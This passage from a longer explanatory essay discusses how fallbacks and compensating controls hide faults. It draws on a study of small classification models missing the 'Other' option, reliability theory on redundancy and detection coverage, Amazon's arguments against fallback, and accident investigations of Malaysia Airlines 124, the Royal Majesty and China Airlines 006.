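Typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text, often have this job. They might decide which department should handle a customer's message, with "Other" as the fallback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives their typical response time as 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model.

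In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models choose the fallback when the rules require it. They used four small open models and three collections of short texts: requests to a digital assistant, questions from bank customers and general factual questions. Each model received a text, a complete list of categories and sixteen options. Fifteen options were single categories, and the sixteenth, "Other", covered all the remaining categories.

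The researchers gave each text to the model four times. In two requests, the text's true category was one of the fifteen options. In the other two, they replaced that option with a different category, so that "Other" became the right choice. They also defined "Other" in two equivalent ways, by listing the categories it covered or by describing it as any category without its own option. They counted a text as passed only if the model chose correctly all four times.

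Pass rates ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%, depending on the model and the collection. The model Intern-Decision had the lowest rate, on the factual questions. It often categorised a question correctly but still chose the wrong option. In a separate test, it correctly categorised 329 of the 500 questions. On those 329, it chose the right option 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when the right answer was "Other" and the rule used the second definition. One question asked how far it is from Denver to Aspen. When the researchers replaced the "distance" option with "mountain", Intern-Decision chose "mountain" instead of "Other".

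Giving the models the correct category did not reliably help. Given the correct category on the factual questions, another model, JevK5, chose correctly every time the category had its own option. When "Other" was right, it chose correctly 71.1% of the time with the first definition and 14.8% with the second. But a model called Kev, given only the category, was right in both situations for more than 98% of the bank questions.

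Xie and colleagues also tested how models choose between a fast answer and a slower, better one. They gave the models estimates of the quality of both answers, the extra cost of the slow one, and a rule for weighing quality against cost. They posed each problem twice, changing the weight on cost so that the right choice was "Fast" in one version and "Defer" in the other. No model got both versions of any problem right, and two always chose "Fast". When the researchers supplied the results of the arithmetic, two of the four models got every pair right.

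Making the models more likely to choose "Other" meant that they missed it less often but chose it unnecessarily more often. With an adjusted threshold, Intern chose "Other" in 75.6% of the factual questions that required it under the second definition, up from 22.6%, but also in 20.6% of the questions that had an option of their own, up from 1.4%.

Intern did better when the model named the category and ordinary code looked up the matching option. This raised the share of factual questions it got right in both situations from 21.0% to 65.8%. The main tests used small models, with about four billion parameters, and measured whether they followed a stated rule, not whether they recognised their own uncertainty. But a designer who relies on such a model to call for help should test the cases in which it ought to call, because a model that never calls would also have a low rate of unnecessary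 calls.

### Continuous correction

A default or a substitute model takes over when the normal method fails, but a feedback controller, such as one that regulates a building's temperature, compensates all the time. It measures how far the output is from its target and pushes it back toward the target, whatever caused the difference.

The strength of the push is the loop gain, *L*, the units of correction per unit of visible deviation. Suppose a disturbance would move the output by *d* if nothing opposed it. The visible deviation is *d* minus the correction, and the correction is *L* times the visible deviation, so the visible deviation is *d*/(1 + *L*) and the correction is *dL*/(1 + *L*).

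With *L* = 99, 1% of the disturbance appears in the output and 99% appears in the effort. If a fault would warm a room by 5 degrees, the cooling system offsets 4.95 degrees of that, and the room warms by 0.05 degrees, which an ordinary thermometer would miss. A better controller leaves less evidence in the output, so a monitor should measure the effort.

Research on industrial processes supports this. Jiang and Tsui showed that the robustness of a proportional-integral controller, a common type that responds to both current and accumulated deviations, makes unexpected shifts hard to detect from the output. In *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) studied how sudden and gradual disturbances affect both the output and the quantity that the controller adjusts. They suggest that charting the two separately may make a disturbance's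 effects easier to understand.

Every controller has a limit. Suppose the cooling system can remove at most 6 degrees' worth of heat, and a leak of hot water into the heating system slowly gets worse:

| Warming the leak would cause without cooling (degrees) | Cooling effort (degrees) | Rise in room temperature (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 5.94 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
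| 8 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

While the leak grows from nothing to 6 degrees, the room temperature barely changes. Once the cooling system reaches its limit, every further degree of leak raises the room temperature. The problem seems to people in the building to have begun that day, though the cooling system has been working harder for months. By then it also has no spare capacity for a hot afternoon. Autopilots can reach their limits in the same way, so a problem that has been growing for some time seems sudden to the crew.

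An engineer's column in the trade magazine Engineered Systems describes a leak at a museum. An air-conditioning unit kept an underground art vault at 70°F, about 21°C. Ten days of data showed a very steady temperature. The hot-water valve was closed most of the time, and the chilled-water valve was usually 30% to 40% open.

The air temperatures inside the unit revealed the fault. Air entered at about 65°F and left at about 70°F, although the heating valve was closed and the chilled-water valve was partly open. The fan was too small to add that much heat. Hot water was leaking past the closed heating valve into the heating coil, and the controller was opening the chilled-water valve to remove the extra heat. The vault stayed at the right temperature, and no one at the museum knew that anything was wrong. Repairing the valve saved more than $4,000 a year in energy.

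Recording the effort was not enough to reveal this fault. A chilled-water valve that is 30% to 40% open looks normal if the vault needs cooling, and the engineer noted that the readings at first seemed to make sense. To see that the effort was excessive, someone had to work out what it should have been from the air temperatures on both sides of the coils.

Software can make that comparison continuously. *Data-Driven Detection of Leaking Valves in Air Handling Units* (2025) gives the same reason why such leaks are hard to find: "compensating controls mask the fault". The researchers ran 80 experiments on a full-size unit in a laboratory, varying the leakage rate, fan speed and water temperature. They trained two models on measurements such as air and water temperatures and water flow. On laboratory runs not used for training, the models distinguished leaking valves from sound ones with 97.4%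 and 99.0% accuracy. The evidence from real buildings is weaker because the researchers had no confirmed record of which valves leaked there.

### Missing entries in the error log

Maintainers learn about many faults from error logs, where a program typically writes an entry when an operation fails. If a fallback produces an acceptable output, the operation counts as a success and may leave no entry. The museum had ten days of detailed records of its valves and temperatures, but none was marked as an error.

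The missing log entries distort decisions about what to repair. A team that ranks repairs by the number of logged errors will give a fault lower priority the more of its failures a fallback covers. If one fault causes ten visible failures a month and another causes a thousand that a fallback covers, the team will fix the first and may never learn of the second.

Compensation also deprives developers of examples they could learn from. When a stronger model quietly takes over the cases that a weaker one cannot handle, the log shows a series of correct answers, and developers cannot use the weaker model's failures to retrain it or to adjust the threshold at which it hands over a case. Filled-in values can do further damage if they enter a training set as though they were measurements. A new model trained on the ward's records would learn from patients with failing livers whom the software had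 recorded as healthy.

The fallback may also go unexamined. If nobody knows how often it runs, nobody has a reason to check its output. Untested fallback code can contain faults too, which is part of Amazon's case against using fallback. The hospital could check the ward's assumed zeros against laboratory results that arrived later only if the software recorded which scores it had assumed.

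## What reliability theory says about unnoticed faults

Only a working backup protects a system, and compensation can hide that a backup has failed. Reliability engineers can calculate how much protection a backup gives and how much of that protection is lost when nobody notices a broken part.

### Voting

Suppose three identical units do the same calculation, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If one unit breaks, the other two outvote it and the output stays right. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derive the benefit from *R*, the chance that a single unit works for a whole mission. All three units work with probability *R*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*), because any of the three can be the broken one. The trio works in either case, so its chance of working is the sum,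 3*R*² − 2*R*³. If *R* is 0.99, the chance of failure falls from 1 in 100 for a single unit to about 3 in 10,000 for the trio.

The benefit of voting shrinks as the mission gets longer, and once *R* drops below 0.5, voting makes the system less reliable than a single unit. Suppose each unit fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that a single unit lasts 1/λ hours on average. With three units running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) hours on average. Voting then requires both remaining units, and one of them fails after another 1/(2λ) hours on average. The total is 5/(6λ), so without repair the three-unit system's mean time to failure is five-sixths of a single unit's.

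Course slides from Purdue University use this result to warn against judging a design by one number. The trio is more reliable than a single unit up to about 0.7/λ hours and less reliable after that. If units last 10,000 hours on average, the trio is the better choice for missions of up to about 6,900 hours. Adding more voting units lowers the mean time to failure further, towards 0.69/λ, according to University of Houston-Clear Lake's *N-Modular Redundancy*.

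For long missions, Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed dividing a computer into many small parts and triplicating each one. A computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission would have a 95% chance if it were divided into 60 triplicated parts, provided the voters never failed.

After one unit in a trio fails, the trio is twice as likely as a single unit to fail in the next hour, yet its output looks the same as before. Replacing the broken unit would restore the protection, but someone has to know that it is broken.

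### The value of noticing

The hospital ward with two links to its laboratory shows how much it helps to know about a failure. Suppose each link fails at a rate λ of 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months) on average. Technicians who know about a failure repair it in 10 hours on average, a rate μ of 0.1 per hour. The detection coverage *c* is the share of failures they learn of immediately. The ward loses its results only when both links are down, and *T* is the average time until that happens.

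Three things contribute to *T*:

- Both links work for 1/(2λ) hours on average, which is 5,000 hours, before one of them fails.
- With probability *c*, the technicians learn of the failure. Either they finish the repair or the second link fails first, and on average one of these happens within 1/(λ + μ) hours, or about 10 hours. The repair comes first with probability μ/(λ + μ), which is 99.9%. The ward then has two working links again and can expect another *T* hours.
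- With probability 1 − *c*, nobody learns of the failure. The ward runs on the remaining link until that fails too, after another 1/λ hours on average, which is 10,000 hours.

Adding these up and moving every *T* to the left gives:

*T*(1 − *c*μ/(λ + μ)) = 1/(2λ) + *c*/(λ + μ) + (1 − *c*)/λ

| Share of failures noticed (*c*) | Mean time until both links are down (hours) | In years |
|---|---|---|
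| 0 | 15,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 60,000 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 465,000 | 53 |
| 0.999 | 2.5 million | 287 |
| 1 | 5 million | 572 |

A single link would last 10,000 hours on average, and adding a second raises that to only 15,000 hours if nobody notices when one fails. Noticing half of the failures barely helps. Most of the gain comes as the share noticed rises through the last few percentage points to 100%, because one missed failure leaves the ward on its last link.

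At a coverage of 0.99, the technicians miss one failure in 100, while the second link fails during a repair only about one time in 1,000. Missed failures are therefore the main danger, and faster repair does little about them. Repairing every known failure instantly would raise the mean time from 465,000 hours to 510,000, but halving the share of missed failures would raise it to about 844,000.

Records from real machines suggest that hardware can achieve very high coverage. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 computers made by Tandem, which specialised in machines with duplicated parts. Gray estimated from the parts' usual failure rates that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these interrupted service.

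Engineers can estimate coverage by fault injection, causing faults on purpose and counting how many the system catches. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such estimates mislead if the faults that occur in use differ from the ones the designers assumed. The hospital could unplug each link at random times and see whether an alert reaches the technicians. But that tests only for a dead link, not for one that drops out for a second at a time or delivers garbled results. The coverage models in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) include intermittent and transient errors as well as permanent ones.

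### Regular checks

In the calculation above, a failure that the technicians miss at first stays hidden until the second link fails. Suppose they instead test both links every *K* hours. The chance that the backup fails between two tests is about λ*K*, and such a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so the backup is not working for about λ*K*/2 of the time. That is 3.6% of the time with a test every 30 days (720 hours) and 0.8% with a weekly test. This approximation is accurate only when λ*K* is small. For a yearly test it gives 44%, but the true figure is about 33%.

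Even infrequent tests make up for a lack of alarms. If the ward had no automatic detection, but technicians tested both links every 30 days and repaired any faults they found, the mean time until both links were down would rise from 15,000 hours to about 145,000. Weekly tests would raise it to about 540,000 hours, which is more than the ward would get without tests from alarms that caught 99% of failures.

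Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, found an even larger effect for archives that keep two copies of their data. Part of a disc can become unreadable or change without anyone noticing until they try to read it, which may never happen in an archive. In their example, such a hidden fault occurs about once every 32 years (280,000 hours). If nobody looks for these faults, the mean time until the archive loses data is also 32 years, so the second copy adds almost nothing. Checking the copies three times a year raises that mean to about 6,100 years and lowers the chance of losing data within 50 years from 79% to 0.8%.

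These figures are for a check that finds every fault and causes none. Baker and colleagues note that fetching and reading backup tapes can damage them, so frequent checks suit discs better than tapes. In Gray's data, maintenance was the largest single cause of failure, at about a quarter of the total once recurring problems with new products were left out. Technicians sometimes unplugged the wrong part, which left the machine with two faults instead of one. Gray still judged that maintaining the machines while they ran did far more good than harm.

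The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires makers of large aircraft to eliminate significant hidden failures where practical and otherwise to keep the time they stay hidden as short as they can. Stricter conditions apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The maker must then show that adding further protection is impractical, that a catastrophe would remain unlikely even with the hidden failure present, and that the combined probability of the hidden failures is at most 1 in 1,000. Any maintenance checks needed to meet these limits become mandatory.

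If the limit of 1 in 1,000 refers to a share of operating time, a part that failed as often as the ward's links would need a test every 20 hours. A maker would more likely choose a better part or add an automatic alarm. Without either, a fault can stay hidden for years, and one airliner's sensor unit flew for four years with a masked fault.

### Faults that strike together

All the calculations for voters and paired links depend on independence, meaning that one unit's failure does not make another's more likely. Lyons and Vanderkulk state this assumption. It would not hold if the ward ran both cables through the same duct, where a builder could cut them together.

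In *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, Arnold (1973) showed that even a few single faults capable of stopping an entire duplicated system can severely shorten its mean time to failure. Suppose the technicians notice every failure, but one first failure in 100 disables both links. The ward's mean time to failure falls from 5 million hours to about 456,000, almost exactly the same drop as when technicians miss one failure in 100.

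In the archive example, Baker and colleagues assumed that after one fault, the next would come ten times sooner than if the two were independent. The mean time to data loss fell from about 6,100 years to about 610. They also describe a data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its operations moved to a backup site across the river, but staff could not get there through the chaos in the streets, and the backup eventually stopped too.

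Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies protect against hardware that wears out, because parts wear out at different times, but not against a design fault that appears every time. Such a fault calls for separately designed versions, because copying a design also copies its mistakes. Gray makes the same point about two processors that run the same program in step, since both will hit any programming bug at the same moment and fail in the same way.

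AI models trained on similar data fall between identical copies and fully separate designs. If a kind of patient is missing from the data, the models may all make the same mistake about that patient. Suppose three models are each wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on 0.03% of cases. But if half of each model's errors are shared by all three because of a gap in the data, the vote is wrong on about 0.5% of cases, which is 17 times as many and about half the error rate of a single model.

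The remaining errors are also the hardest to detect, because a system that measures confidence by comparing three models will report high confidence when all three make the same error. The size of the problem depends on how much two models have in common, so a designer should count the errors they share on the same test cases before using one as a backup for the other.

### Fail-fast design

Gray proposes raising detection coverage by building every part so that it either works properly or stops, a property called fail-fast. A fail-fast program checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. When it finds an error, it signals a failure and stops, so the error cannot spread to other programs. Other parts can also watch for regular "I am alive" messages and treat their absence as a failure. A spare then takes over within seconds.

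*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) sets a stricter standard, the fail-stop processor, which halts after any internal failure and before the effects of the failure become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) explains that halting is not enough when a task has a deadline, because other processors must be able to detect the halt and read a safe record of the halted processor's work so that they can continue it.

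Real processors only approximate this standard, and Schneider notes that most do not come close. An approximation that can cope with one failure runs the same program on two processors and compares their results whenever they try to save something that other machines can read. If the results differ, both processors halt, because the comparison shows that one is wrong but not which. The second processor therefore serves to expose an error, not to outvote it. The system keeps three copies of the saved data so that one faulty copy cannot corrupt the record.

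Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, point out that when there is no limit on how long a message may take, no computer can reliably tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. Ward staff have the same difficulty if their screen shows no new results, because the link may be down or the laboratory may have nothing to send. If the laboratory's system sent a message every minute, even an empty one, the software could raise an alarm after a few minutes without one, though it would occasionally raise a false alarm.

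Gray anticipated the objection that a system made of fail-fast parts would be "reliable but unavailable", because something would always be stopping. Gray defined reliability as not doing the wrong thing and availability as doing the right thing on time. Gray's solution was to run programs in pairs, so that when one stops, the other takes over within milliseconds. Parts stop so that the whole system can continue, so the fail-fast argument supports reported fallback at least as much as it supports abstention.

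Having a second program take over when the first stops works because most software bugs that survive testing depend on rare timing or an unusual machine state. Gray looked at the error logs of several dozen systems that used a second program to retry the work in this way. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the second program.

But people do not always repair the faults they notice. A Tandem study that Gray cites found that many outages came from known bugs for which the customer had not installed the available fix. Customers were slow to make changes and relied on the machine's fault tolerance in the meantime. According to the study, this was partly right for software, because a new version can introduce new bugs, and a fix should be installed early only if the bug is causing outages. Hardware repairs could not wait, because a dead disc leaves its partner without a backup, whereas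 both programs can still run after a bug that disappears on a second attempt.

### Amazon's case against fallback

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (Gabrielson, 2019) explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback in its online services. Gabrielson, an engineer at the company, based the article on an internal paper from 2006. The article distinguishes fallback from failover, which repeats the same work on another copy. By that distinction, the ward's second link is failover and its assumed bilirubin value is fallback.

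The article begins with a program on a single computer that requests memory and gets none. A programmer could add a second method that uses slower storage instead. This would be hard to test, because the computer has probably run out of memory by the time the program needs the second method, and a test that fakes the refusal does not recreate that condition. The second method can also fail. It must have some drawback, or the program would always use it. Here the drawback is speed, so the user has a slow program on a computer that is already short of memory. Years may pass before the code first runs, and by then the programmers may have forgotten how it works. Gabrielson recommends letting most such programs crash.

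Reporting a fault can cause further problems. A program that writes a detailed error message for every failure may slow down or fill the disk when failures suddenly become common. A design that reports its fallbacks therefore needs a way to record them that takes little time and storage, such as a running count.

The article's main example is an outage at Amazon around 2001. The company had started showing shipping speeds for every product on its website. The speeds came from a supply-chain database, which could not keep up with the requests because some pages listed 25 or more products. Engineers fixed this by giving each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. They also added a fallback: if a server's cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

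This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every server queried the database at once, which locked it up. The web servers were all waiting for the database, so the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses around the world used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

An engineer who tested the fallback by switching off one cache would have wrongly concluded that it worked. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are 100 servers and each cache answers 95% of its server's requests, leaving 5% for the database. If one cache fails, its server sends 20 times as many requests to the database, but the total load rises by only 19%. If all the caches fail, the total load is 20 times the normal level.

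Gabrielson also finds a contradiction in the design. If the database could have handled all the requests, the servers would not have needed caches. If it could not, the fallback was bound to overload it in the one situation where every server needed the fallback.

Amazon prefers several alternatives:

- Engineers spend their effort on making the normal method more reliable, for example by choosing a database that fails less often.
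- A service that fails returns an error, and the program that called it tries again. Amazon's own software tools for customers do this automatically.
- A service sends out data before anyone needs it. Amazon's cloud servers receive their security credentials in advance, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in the supply does no harm.
- If a second method is unavoidable, the service runs both methods all the time and uses answers from each. Gabrielson counts this as failover, because neither method is then a rarely used reserve.

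Retries can themselves become a hidden fallback if a service needs few of them for months and then suddenly needs many. Amazon therefore tracks how often its services retry and alerts the responsible team when the rate is high. Some services send the same request to several computers every time and use the first answer, so a failure adds no extra load.

Running both methods all the time also checks for hidden faults. If the ward received 200 results a day and sent them over its two links in turn, it would test each link about every 14 minutes. By the λ*K*/2 rule, a link would be dead without anyone noticing about 0.001% of the time. That holds only if the software reports a failed delivery to the technicians as well as resending the result over the other link.

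The article's evidence is one detailed outage and one company's experience. The article gives no count of the times fallback kept a service running, and engineers would seldom have noticed a fallback that worked. The objections to rarely used code are still persuasive, because they follow from how seldom it runs and apply to any system that keeps such code in reserve.

### Users who cannot retry

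Returning an error is a good policy for a service whose callers can wait and try again. Most of Amazon's callers are programs that can retry a moment later, and a customer can buy a book without knowing its shipping speed. But computers that control aircraft, engines and launch vehicles must supply correct control inputs every 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*. An aircraft's controls need a command in every interval, so the designers have to provide another source of commands in advance.

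Retrying also works only for faults that go away. Nearly all the software faults in Gray's logs did, but if an AI adviser's training data included no patients of a certain kind, a second attempt won't supply the missing information. The user needs an answer from another source, such as a doctor or a different test, which is a fallback in Gabrielson's terms.

When a decision-support system abstains, people often have to take over its work. If the ward's software withheld every total during a link failure, the nurses would all phone the laboratory for results, much as Amazon's servers all turned to one database. They would also have to add up the scores by hand, which they seldom do while the software works. Abstaining can therefore cause the same sudden load and unpractised procedure that Gabrielson warns about. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. When an airport's display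 boards fail, staff have to write flight information on whiteboards, however badly that works, because passengers still need to find their gates.

For these cases, Gabrielson advises using the fallback as often as possible in normal operation. Nurses could score one patient by hand each week. For every patient whose bilirubin result had arrived, the software could calculate a second total using the assumed normal value, and record how often the two totals fell on opposite sides of the threshold for calling the intensive-care team. The hospital would then have an estimate of the missed calls before it had to rely on the assumed value. The estimate would apply to results lost by a broken link, but not to tests nobody had ordered.

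## Transport accidents in which compensation hid a fault

A Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flew for four years with a masked fault. On 1 August 2005, as flight 124, it was climbing from Perth, Australia, on autopilot when its nose rose sharply and it lost so much speed that it nearly stalled. Investigators traced the event to a sensor that had broken in June 2001. In this accident, a ship's grounding and the loss of control of two other airliners, equipment kept the output close to normal after a part had failed. The people in charge learned how serious the problem was only when the equipment could no longer compensate.

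### Malaysia Airlines 124

The Boeing 777 has a unit that measures the aircraft's motion and sends the results to the autopilot, the flight computers and the pilots' displays. It contains six accelerometers, six gyroscopes (which measure rotation) and four processors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) explains that the unit could lose a part in any of these groups and still count as fit to fly. Airlines could therefore put off repairs, which saved money and kept aircraft on schedule.

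On 13 June 2001, accelerometer number 5 failed and gave high readings, whereas most failed accelerometers read zero. The unit's software excluded it and used the others, and the aircraft's maintenance computer logged a message about an internal failure. Engineers could read the message at a terminal while the aircraft was on the ground, but the pilots could not see it.

If more parts of the same kind had failed in the unit, a status message would have appeared on the pilots' display, and the airline would have had three days to replace it. The maintenance message alone came with no deadline. Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided whether to act on it "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". Some replaced the unit straight away, and others waited for the status message. Malaysia Airlines had removed a unit because of this maintenance message in November 2000, although that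 unit was only a temporary replacement.

A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005. Each was the first failure in its group, and the message for such failures was already on record, so neither produced a new one. An engineer reading the log would have found the same entry after three failures as after one. The unit's own memory held the details, but investigators read them in a laboratory only after the accident.

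The unit also had a software error. Whenever someone switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on again, the unit restarted, and the software that chose sensors for the flight controls no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed. The maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the start-up routine did not check it. The error had no visible effect until 1 August 2005, when accelerometer 6 also failed. The software then excluded number 6 and started using number 5 again.

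The aircraft was then passing 36,571 feet at 271 knots. The unit marked the false readings as valid, and the autopilot responded to them. The nose rose to about 18 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 10,560 feet per minute, more than seven times its previous rate. It reached 41,480 feet while its speed fell to 158 knots, and the control columns shook to warn of a stall. Meanwhile, the pilots' speed display had indicated that the aircraft was close to flying too fast and too slowly at the same time.

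The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft descended to just under 37,000 feet. When the crew tried to use the autopilot again, the nose rose once more and the aircraft climbed to 39,000 feet. They then flew mostly by hand and landed in Perth 35 minutes after the trouble began.

The masking had also left the pilots unprepared, as Johnson and Holloway (2007) show in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*. Boeing's other aircraft came with a checklist for unreliable airspeed readings, but the 777 did not, because its designers expected the unit to detect a bad source and switch to another without the pilots' help. Johnson and Holloway consider the omission reasonable, since crews find long handbooks hard to use. As a result, however, the crew had no procedure for the contradictory warnings they faced and did not know which instruments to trust. When designers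 hide a first failure because pilots do not need to act on it, the training and manuals are unlikely to cover the failure that follows.

Redundancy also made the upset less severe in this case, and Johnson and Holloway do not argue against it. The flight computer compared the unit's readings with those of a separate backup unit and, for some measurements, used the middle value. Boeing had concluded during development that the false readings this function guarded against could not occur, but kept the function anyway. The ATSB found that it prevented a more severe upset.

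The ATSB named the software error as the main contributing factor. Certification tests had missed it because none combined a sensor stuck at a high reading, a restart and a second failure. The investigators also noted that the crew had tried to disconnect the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, but left it armed, which complicated the recovery. The fallback was reported to the maintainers, but no rule required them to act on it, and the airline's decision to keep the unit in service does not appear among the findings. Replacing the unit at any time in those four years would have removed accelerometer 5 and prevented this accident.

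Afterwards the manufacturer corrected the software and Boeing added an unreliable-airspeed checklist. The airline told its pilots to check for failed accelerometers before each flight, which gave them information that only engineers could see before.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot steered a programmed route using positions from a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed.

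Dead reckoning is a sensible fallback for a short gap, but on this ship it did not correct for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a nautical mile per hour. The bridge display showed the ship on its planned route, but after 33 hours the ship was about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) west of that route.

The receiver signalled the change to dead reckoning in four ways:

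- It chirped for one second. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably could not hear it.
- It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's position from this screen every hour, but none of them noticed the letters.
- It changed a code in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the code.
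- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm. The company that installed the equipment had not connected one.

The third signal failed because two manufacturers made different assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had it identify itself as a GPS device in either mode and relied on the code to mark bad data. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS device that lost its satellites to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The industry data standard had no agreed way to show that a receiver of this type had switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB still concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the code, because the company claimed its equipment was compatible with the standard.

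The autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two calculations contained the same error and agreed almost exactly. At the ship's average rate of drift, a comparison with its true position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes.

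The officers had some reason to trust the alarm. When poor reception had disturbed the GPS signal on earlier voyages, the map on the display had jumped about and the alarm had usually sounded, so they had learned to expect these signs when GPS data was bad. A complete loss of the signal was less noticeable than a partial one, because dead reckoning produced a smooth and plausible track.

Some evidence on the bridge was independent of the autopilot. The ship had a second navigation receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. They marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour but took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the display. No one acted on the automatic log on the bridge's rear wall, which recorded courses of 197 and 0 degrees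 for almost the whole voyage while the ship was steering about 336.

The officers could also have discovered the error by looking outside. On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have been, and assumed it was that buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 nautical miles away, that marked a wreck. The second officer, who took over at eight o'clock, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then red lights, then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing. The depth alarm was set to zero metres instead of the usual three. At the usual setting, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

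The ship ran aground at 22:25 on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated equipment first among the probable causes. It also cited the cruise line's training, flaws in the equipment's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The officers' conduct on the last evening was poor, but the ship had already been drifting off course for about 30 hours when the chief officer misidentified the buoy. Even a good lookout cannot see a drift of half a knot in the open ocean, so during those hours the officers depended on their instruments, and the only ones they used gave the wrong position.

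### Two autopilots at their limits

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on its right wing failed to speed up with the others. About a minute and a half later, the engine stopped. The crew knew about the fault but didn't know how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the aircraft level.

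With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but this autopilot controlled roll only with surfaces on the wings. Its strongest correction was equivalent to turning the pilot's control wheel about 23 degrees. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) show what happened as it approached that limit:

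| Time | Control wheel (degrees) | Bank of the aircraft (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7 left | 2 left |
| 10:13:10 | 20 left | 3 left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9 left, the limit | 3 left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9 left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22 left | 23 right |
| 10:14:50 | 20 left | 64 right |

The aircraft's bank angle hardly changed for more than a minute while the control wheel turned three times as far. Similarly, the room with the leaking valve stayed cool while its cooling system worked harder. After the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft rolled from 3 degrees left to 64 degrees right in 67 seconds.

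The captain was watching the airspeed, which had fallen from 251 to 221 knots. At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, apparently without realising how far the aircraft had banked. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where the pilots could not tell which way up they were. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, after falling about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. Forces of around five times gravity had torn off parts of the tail, and two people were seriously injured.

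The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and that overreliance on the autopilot contributed. The evidence against the captain is strong. Losing one of four engines at cruising altitude is not an emergency, and the crew had more than three minutes to respond. The training manual called for using the rudder to bring the control wheel near centre, then disconnecting the autopilot. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, worked throughout, and the first officer warned the captain about the bank.

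But the report also states that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The psychologist Donald Norman later developed this point into an argument for better feedback from automation. Until 10:13:58 the attitude indicator showed nothing alarming. The only clear sign of the growing problem was the control wheel turning in front of the captain. Pilots did not normally include the wheel when they scanned their instruments, and the captain did not have a hand on it.

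Earlier maintenance had also failed to fix the engine fault. The engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days. Each time, the crew restarted it at a lower altitude, and mechanics inspected it or replaced parts. After the second flight, it ran normally on the ground. A detailed examination, done only after the accident, found wear of about four thousandths of an inch in the fuel control, which slightly reduced the fuel supply when the engine had to speed up. This fault had its greatest effect at high altitude, but mechanics could test the engine only on the ground.

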